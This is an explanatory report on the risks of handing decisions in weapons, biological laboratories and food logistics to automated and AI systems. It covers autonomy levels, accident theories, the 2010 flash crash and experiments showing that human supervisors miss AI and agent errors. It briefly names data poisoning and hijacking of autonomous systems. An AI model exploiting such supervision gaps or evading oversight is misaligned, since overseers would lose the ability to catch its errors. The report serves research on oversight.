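# The risks of giving AI systems control of weapons, biological research and food supply

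## What handing a decision to a machine means

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, including making decisions. A thermostat turns the heating on at a set temperature, so no one has to decide when to do it. Newer systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI), software that mostly learns from examples how to recognise objects, forecast quantities or draw up plans. Armed forces use it to find targets and steer drones. Biological laboratories connect it to robots that mix, incubate and measure samples, and food companies use it to forecast demand, place orders and move stock through warehouses.

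Handing a decision to a machine is itself a decision, and people make it about both minor and serious matters. In an interview with Conn (2017) for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gave the example of a walking robot, which chooses where to put each foot because somebody decided to let it. Few people would object to that, but people disagree about whether to let a machine choose whom a weapon kills.

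### The steps of a decision

Most decisions involve sensing what is there, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) builds a framework on these four steps. Engineers can automate each step separately and to a different degree, so calling a machine "automated" is not very informative unless we also say which steps it performs. A smoke alarm senses and interprets, and the people in the building choose what to do and act. With a "fire and forget" missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the type, a person identifies the target and the missile carries out the attack alone.

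Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the autonomy levels now used for AI back to it. At the first level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at the tenth, it acts without regard to the person. If an operator looks away and doesn't respond, the computer therefore does nothing at level five but acts at level six.

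*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, a 2014 flight-simulator study, tested how pilots perform when a computer takes over parts of an attack. Twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and hit targets. In one condition they did everything by hand. In another the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release, and in a third the computer released the weapon too. Tracking and monitoring stayed manual throughout. The pilots tracked worst when they also did all the targeting themselves, which suggests that automating one task freed attention for another. The group was small and the attacks were simulated, but buyers of automation hope for this effect.

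A person who makes only the final decision may still depend on the machine for the information behind it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, pointed out that modern crews seldom see an enemy ship or missile directly; they see computers' interpretations of radar, sonar and satellite data. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, an article on his work, concludes that someone who gets all their information from the machine is hardly an independent check on it.

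### In, on and out of the loop

The common vocabulary for all this comes from the military debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much a person has to do with their use of force. The same terms work for any machine:

- With a **human in the loop**, the system proposes an action and cannot carry it out until a person approves.
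- With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With the **human out of the loop**, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it in time.

**Decision support**, the level below all of these, is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the action to a person. An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

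Two further terms describe how a system works, however much humans supervise it. In a **closed loop**, a system acts, measures the result and uses it to choose its next action. The loop may still include a human, if the system stops for approval before each new round. An **AI agent** is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button as examples of such actions.

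Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult a person before each step, while a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has a lot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a claim from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of agents that can run any task from start to finish, but by Feng and colleagues' definition, the simple calculation program is already close to fully autonomous.

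The same scale applies to quite different machines. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications of any kind, uses four levels that run from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop". The examples below follow a similar order and do not describe particular sites.

| | Drone | Robotic laboratory | Food warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (decision support) | Software marks a vehicle on the screen as a likely tank; the pilot flies and fires | Software ranks possible experiments; a scientist picks one and sets it up | Software forecasts demand for lettuce; a buyer writes the order |
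| Action after approval (in the loop) | The drone locks on and waits for the operator's consent | The system programs the robots; a scientist releases the run | The system prepares the order and the delivery; a manager confirms both |
| Action under supervision (on the loop) | The drone attacks unless the operator aborts | The robots run and adjust the experiment while a scientist watches and can stop them | The system orders and ships while a manager watches and can cancel |
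| Unsupervised action (out of the loop) | The drone searches an area and attacks with no radio link | The robots choose and run new experiments overnight with nobody on call | The system buys, releases and discards stock all weekend with nobody checking |

A scientist doesn't have to be in the laboratory, or even in the same country, because cloud laboratories run experiments that customers order through software.

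The same weapon can operate under different levels of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The people who write the operating procedure set the level of control, and they can change it without buying a new drone.

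A supervised drone loses its supervisor if its radio link fails, and whether it then turns back or carries on depends on its design. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could keep adjusting its course after losing the signal.

The scope of a person's approval also matters. US policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous, its term for having a human in the loop, if an operator has selected either an individual target or a "specific target group". In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against one formation of tanks, seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but may not have approved a hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to it. A warehouse manager who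 approves a reordering rule in spring and never sees the orders it generates in December is in a similar position.

Human Rights Watch classed weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the human's oversight was very limited. Supervisors also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. Diplomats and lawyers disagree about how much human involvement is enough. They debate this under the term "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires a person to understand a use of force and be able to decide on it or stop it.

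Whether fully autonomous weapons already exist depends on how they are defined, and the definitions are loose enough that people disagree. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that they did not exist. Just Security says that Israel's Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably one. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly selects and attacks targets alone. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

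CSIS also points out that a drone may simply fly to the coordinates it receives, while software elsewhere merges the sensor data, picks the targets and assigns the drones. In that case, a rule that covers only the drone would not cover the choice of targets.

### Why weapons, biology and food

CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, lists sixteen sectors whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. They include the defence industrial base, food and agriculture, and healthcare and public health. NIST's *critical infrastructure sectors*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives a presidential directive, PPD-21, as the source of the list. These three sectors only loosely match the fields this report covers. The defence sector includes the companies that make weapons but not the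 soldiers who fire them, and biological laboratories have no sector of their own, though many serve the health sector.

Mistakes in weapons, biological research and food supply have physical effects that are sometimes irreversible. A bank can usually reverse a mistaken payment, but nobody can undo a missile strike or collect a microbe once it has spread outside the laboratory. A food company can recall a contaminated batch, but not from the people who have eaten it. The effects can also be large, because one piece of software may run a whole fleet of drones or every warehouse in a chain and repeat the same mistake in each. Most errors in a food warehouse spoil a few pallets of lettuce, and a sensible policy would not treat them like errors in a missile battery.

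### The case for delegation

Speed is the most widely accepted reason for handing a decision to a machine. Many countries use defensive weapons that respond automatically to incoming munitions, because a person may have no time to consider each one. Even campaigners for tighter limits accept this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon may kill, but exempts time-critical defensive systems. The minimum is meant to address the risk that an operator with less time can end up approving the strike without judging it.

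Most drones also need constant radio contact with an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. CSIS writes that most of them then fall out of the sky or drift off course. A drone that can finish its task alone is still useful when its signal is jammed, and the Congressional Research Service says people expect autonomous weapons to be used mainly where communications are poor or absent.

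Labour is scarce too. According to CSIS, a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Replacing soldiers at the front with machines also spares lives, sometimes many more than the crew of one aircraft. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Human Rights Watch agrees that lower military casualties are good, but fears that leaders will go to war more readily when their own troops are safe.

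The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons at the time, so it had an interest in making this argument. The mechanism is still plausible, since a machine does not fire out of fear or anger.

Automation offers routine benefits in laboratories and warehouses. A robot measures the thousandth sample the same way as the first, while a tired technician may slip. If it can also choose the next experiment overnight, there is less waiting between one result and the next test, which could speed up medical research. Automated ordering can keep food moving when a company cannot fill its night shift, and a forecast that tracks sales closely should reduce waste. The size of these gains depends on the site and the quality of the system. The fair comparison is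 with the people who would otherwise do the job on an ordinary shift, who also make mistakes.

### Four ways to cause harm

The simplest risk is that **the system makes an error**. It can misread a sensor or meet a situation unlike anything in its training examples. Breaking Defense gives the example of targeting software that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. A person reviewing the decision might catch the error, given time to check. Danzig thinks error deserves as much attention as malevolence. In his view, errors happen even though the people involved are often clever, because the technology is too complex and opaque for them to understand fully.

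A system can also work exactly as designed but pursue a badly chosen goal. Greene compares this with giving an employee a problem and saying "Go figure it out". The employer does not need to add that the solution must not involve murder or use up all the company's money, because any employee knows that. A machine may lack this background knowledge or give it no weight. Software with the single goal of cutting food waste could succeed by holding so little stock that one late lorry leaves the shops empty, even if its forecasts were perfect.

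**An attacker can take the system over.** Attackers can break into the controls and send false commands, or they can corrupt the examples from which the software learns, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned system makes errors that look accidental, and investigators may find it hard to tell whether someone planned them. Just Security lists hacking among the standing weaknesses of autonomous weapons, along with unintended attacks and unforeseen interactions with the surroundings.

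Finally, **a person with legitimate or purchased access can use the system to do harm**. One of Human Rights Watch's fears is that a government might turn obedient weapons on its own citizens. In biology the problem is called dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both medicine and deliberate harm.

The main subjects here are error, badly chosen goals and hostile takeover. In each, the machine does something the people responsible for it did not want, so it makes sense to ask whether they could have noticed and stopped it. That question matters less for deliberate misuse, because the person at the controls is the one doing the harm, so requiring that person's approval does not prevent it.

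## Theories of why automated control of dangerous systems fails

On 28 March 1979, a seal leaked at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but they needed a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for a Washington think tank.

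The operators had the authority to step in from the first second, but they didn't know what was wrong. The accident prompted a theory of why this happens, and later writers have added other reasons people lose control of automated systems.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which deal well with single failures. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four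 on its own.

Perrow thinks two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other outside the expected sequence. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one is complex. By contrast, Perrow calls an assembly line linear, because a fault in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

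The second property is tight coupling, in which a failure spreads from one part to the next faster than people can intervene. Tightly coupled processes cannot wait, their steps have a fixed order, and few substitutes are available. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision later. Perrow calls accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they may be rare but nobody can design them out.

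He puts weapon systems in this group and lists genetic engineering and missile defences in space among the newer risky systems. His criteria fit a missile-defence battery well. The battery can't delay its response to an incoming missile, and it depends on radars, identification signals and neighbouring units that can interfere with each other.

A biological laboratory is harder to classify because its coupling can change. The work is complex because living material behaves in unexpected ways. The coupling is loose at first, since a technician can often stop a robot and put the samples in a freezer, but once something escapes, nobody can pause the process. Food logistics is mostly linear. Tinned food is also loosely coupled, because tins keep and one brand can replace another. Fresh milk is more tightly coupled, because it leaves much less time to correct a mistake.

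Automation can make a system both more tightly coupled and more complex. A company that trusts its forecasts may cut its spare stock, and so lose the time it would have had to fix a wrong order. If it also connects its ordering, storage and delivery software, a fault in one can affect the others in new ways.

Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need fast decisions from the centre, where someone can see the whole system, but complex systems need decisions by the people nearest the equipment, who are the only ones likely to understand an odd combination of small faults. He finds no clear solution short of a massive redesign. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommends abandoning it, scaling it back sharply, or rebuilding it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

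Normal accident theory explains fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow himself says that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each. The theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually, and no number of safe years can disprove that. It is more useful for comparing designs. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled once technology made separation rules and narrow flight lanes feasible.

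### Whether a good organisation can prevent them

A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that good organisation can prevent serious accidents even in hazardous work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's main recommendations, including redundant channels of communication and decision-making, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and learning from near misses. The school's favourite example is the aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents.

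The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The case favoured the optimists, since few organisations have had more money, discipline or reason to be careful. According to *Book Reviews The Limits of Safety*, he applied the theories to the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organisation NORAD and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule.

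The record was worse than high reliability theory would predict. Sagan's *The limits of safety* describes false warnings during the Cuban crisis that led pilots and radar operators to believe the United States was under nuclear attack. In another case, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on the two arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research, adds that extra safety devices often produced hidden failures that affected several devices together. It also attributes these organisations' limited learning from accidents to the parochial interests of people inside them.

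None of these incidents led to a nuclear war. A defender of high reliability theory can say that the safeguards held, while Sagan can answer that they held by a smaller margin than outsiders knew. A near miss supports both readings because one safeguard failed but something else worked. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* criticizes both schools, calls Perrow's "unnecessarily pessimistic", and proposes a systems approach to safety instead.

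Sagan's cases are strong evidence against the idea that careful people and backups are enough. They don't show that training and learning are useless, and Perrow agrees that trying harder reduces failures. But the high reliability approach needs people who know the system well and practise on it constantly, and automation tends to take that practice away.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explains that a designer who sees the operator as unreliable automates everything that can be automated. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest cases. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

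Meanwhile, the operator loses the ability to handle those cases. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people build it up only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of her day relied on former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire the same skills.

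Third, operators lose their sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine hasn't had this preparation, and usually takes over because something has already gone wrong.

Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice if an alarm fails. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging whether a particular decision is right. A controller that works well can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large.

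The crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, fits her account. According to Breaking Defense, a minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch off without warning, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. The junior pilot at the controls pulled up until the plane stalled, which the normal computerised protections would have prevented. The automation worked until conditions became unusual, and the pilot then had seconds to do a task he seldom practised.

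Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators where that isn't practical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to act. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a later paper that borrows her title, argues that the problems remain unresolved.

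### Interaction at machine speed

Several automated systems can also cause harm together when each is doing what its owner set it to do. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints much of the report's summary. The trouble began in E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

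1. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however short the time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very fast and hold little stock, were among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and their total trading came to nearly 140,000. As volume rose, the program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
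3. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. This carried the fall into the stock market.
4. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders resold contracts to each other. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell a further 1.7% in about the same time.
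5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Tying sales to volume normally makes sense because a busy market can usually absorb more. In this case, much of the volume came from computers passing the same contracts around, so the program's own selling helped raise the volume that set its speed. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

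A second crisis followed in individual shares, and safety devices contributed to it. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could assess them. When many of these systems paused at about the same time, buyers disappeared. Some firms went back to manual trading, but their staff could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume and had to focus on a few securities. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the earlier ones. The five-second stop in Chicago worked better than the firms' own pauses, probably because it stopped both buyers and sellers.

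Experts still dispute the cause of the crash. Scharre notes that the US Justice Department indicted a London-based trader for market manipulation in 2015, and that a senior official at one of the two regulators said his conduct was significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. Independent research pointed to a combination of causes. In these analyses, automated trading at least made the fall worse.

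Scharre argues that opposing autonomous weapons could set off a comparable spiral. Rival armies don't share their software, so neither can test how the two systems will behave together, and each has a reason to provoke the other's system into a mistake. If a border incident led one side's weapons to fire and the other's to respond, the exchange could escalate before a commander understood what was happening. Regulators can halt trading in a market, but in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A 2018 Foreign Policy article calls the danger a "flash war".

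The argument rests on an imperfect analogy between warfare and electronic trading. Missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them, which causes delays that trading lacks. Governments could also agree in advance on pauses and on ways to signal an accident, but they would have to believe each other during a crisis. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles in 1983, a hotline to Washington existed. Scharre points out that an American denial would have offered little reassurance, because the United States would also have denied a real attack.

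### Goals that omit something

The fund's program followed its instructions exactly, but the instructions left out price. A stock-ordering rule lets us calculate the effect of the same kind of omission in food supply.

Suppose a shop must decide how much of a product to stock before it knows the demand. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit left over. An extra unit is worth ordering as long as the expected saving from avoiding a shortage exceeds the expected cost of a leftover. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is no higher than the stock Q, the two balance when

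Cu × (1 − F(Q)) = Co × F(Q), which gives F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit short costs the shop 4 in lost profit, and each leftover unit costs it 1. The rule gives 4/5, so the system stocks about 117 units, enough to cover demand in 80% of periods. If the product matters to people's health, a shortage also harms customers who go without, and that harm doesn't appear in the shop's accounts. Counting it might raise the loss from each missing unit from 4 to 99. The rule then gives 99/100, so the system stocks about 147 units.

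| | Stock of 117 | Stock of 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running out | 20% | 1% |
| Average shortage per period | 2.2 units | 0.07 units |
| Average surplus per period | 19 units | 47 units |
| Average cost to the shop | 28 | 47 |
| Average cost including public harm | 240 | 53 |

The system is right to order 117 if its goal is to minimize the company's own costs. That goal leaves out the harm to the public, which is left short in one period out of five, and a better forecasting model would not correct the omission. A manager who has to approve each order might not correct it either, because every order is right by the company's measure.

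The figure of 99 is only an illustration. For lettuce, 4 to 1 may be reasonable, and a stock of 147 would waste a lot of it. For infant formula, the higher figure is easier to defend. Someone has to decide how much a shortage matters to people outside the company, and the software will use whatever number it is given. The problem is harder with weapons. A system that scores plans by the number of enemy vehicles destroyed also needs a value for the risk to civilians, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

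### Copies that fail together

People who do the same job make different mistakes. If a hundred buyers each forecast demand for milk, some will order too much and others too little, and the errors partly cancel. If a hundred shops run the same model on similar data, they will tend to err in the same direction on the same day. Scharre argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may likewise exist in all weapons of its type, so large numbers could fail at once and even attack their own side. An enemy who learns how to fool one of them can also fool the rest.

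Backups also protect less when they share a weakness, because a single fault can disable several at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the backup generators started as planned. A tsunami more than 40 feet high then came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled twelve of the thirteen generators. Using a second copy of an AI model to check the first has a similar problem, because an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The more often the two fail together, the less protection the second copy adds, as calculated in a later section.

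An advantage of using identical copies of an AI system is that a developer who finds a flaw can correct them all with one update. Human staff also share blind spots because they learn from the same manuals. Whether the copies are more dangerous than human staff overall depends largely on how much harm they can do before someone notices that they are failing in the same way.

### Competition

Even leaders who accept all these arguments may delegate more to machines than they would like. Suppose two rival armies must each choose whether to require a person's approval for every strike or let machines decide faster. Each army would most like to be the only one that delegates, then for both to require approval, then for both to delegate, and would least like to be the only one that requires approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each army does better by delegating whatever its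 rival does, so both delegate, although both would have preferred that neither did.

Companies face similar pressure. In the stock example, the shop that holds enough stock for the public pays 19 more per period than a rival that doesn't, and the rival can use the saving to cut prices. Perrow describes how competition pushes private operators to run risky systems hotter and faster. He also writes about a large reinsurance company that made more from moving premiums between currencies than from insuring carefully. It cut its property inspectors and accepted riskier buildings, and the public suffered the additional fires and explosions.

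Even without AI, such pressure can take choices away from leaders. In 1914 each great power feared that its enemies would mobilise first. Breaking Defense recounts that the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals said no, because the mobilisation plan was too interwoven to change.

But the dilemma depends on how armies rank these outcomes. If delegated weapons often hit the wrong targets or their own troops, an army may be better off keeping human approval whatever its rival does. If delegating alone is only slightly worse than mutual restraint, both sides can hold back as long as each trusts the other to do so. An agreement that both can verify would help in that case, as would public evidence of how often these systems fail, but armies that believe speed decides battles will be much harder to persuade.

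### Human control fails too

None of this shows that people would do better. Perrow describes a case in which two American fighter pilots shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The pilots themselves made the final decision to attack, after challenging the helicopters by radio and flying past once to look at them.

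Other cases support keeping a human in control. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a missile by remote control towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the missile into an empty field. Scharre uses the episode to show what a person can add, since nobody had told the crew to expect a church. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, but that procedures and automation would seldom work without people who adapt them to circumstances.

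Individual cases cannot show whether human or automated control is safer on average. Scharre accepts that automation may outperform people under normal conditions. He worries more about "damage potential", the harm a system can do after it starts to fail and before someone corrects it. A weapon that errs less often than a soldier could still do more harm in total if nobody can stop it before it has used all its ammunition.

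Scharre prefers to combine automation, for speed and precision, with a person, for judgement. He took his model from chess, in which teams of people and computers had beaten either alone. But he noted that when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected that time limit to lengthen as computers improved, until people added nothing no matter how much time they had.

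## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Scharre's chess example suggests that a hurried person may add nothing to a machine's decision. Psychologists test this by giving people an automated aid, making it fail on purpose and counting how often people notice the failure. They distinguish two kinds of error, both forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid didn't report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it.

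### Relying on an aid that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

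Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the computer did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because it helped them with the other events. The computer was right 88% of the time, so the students were about as reliable as the computer they were supposed to check. They didn't think it was infallible, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

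Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to judge an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could switch to it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

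People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. Self-confidence also mattered. With AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

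Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5, so most of them had good reason to want help. The survey is therefore better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of how much harm results from following it.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A supervisor could make mistakes of this kind and still improve the overall result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or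 the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended on which partner was stronger. If people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
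| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. The results fit Bainbridge's warning about operators who have to judge a machine that does the task better than they do. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A supervisor who lowers it by rejecting some good proposals may still be worth having if they stop the few errors that would kill someone.

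Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain undetected errors.

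### Checking the work of AI agents

An aid like the one in the flight experiment gives one instruction at a time, whereas an AI agent may produce a finished piece of work that looks plausible. The supervisor then has to check whether it is correct.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who could program in Python. Each gave a coding agent six small tasks. In two tasks the agent produced correct code, in two its code failed an automatic check, and in two the code contained a fault that the check didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing the check did not prove the code correct. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the check missed and that had usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

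In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the automatic check, but what they did often had little chance of revealing the fault. One program, meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and still missed the fault.

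*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, twelve employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the supervisor could watch each step and intervene.

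Checking was easier in the older flight experiment than in these studies, because the students had a reliable gauge in front of them and only had to glance at it. A person supervising an agent must first work out what could have gone wrong and then devise a test for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output is therefore not enough, and that people need to supervise the work as it happens.

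### Why supervisors miss errors

When an AI system works correctly for a long time, checking it seems pointless. One regular user of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Their experiment offers some support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

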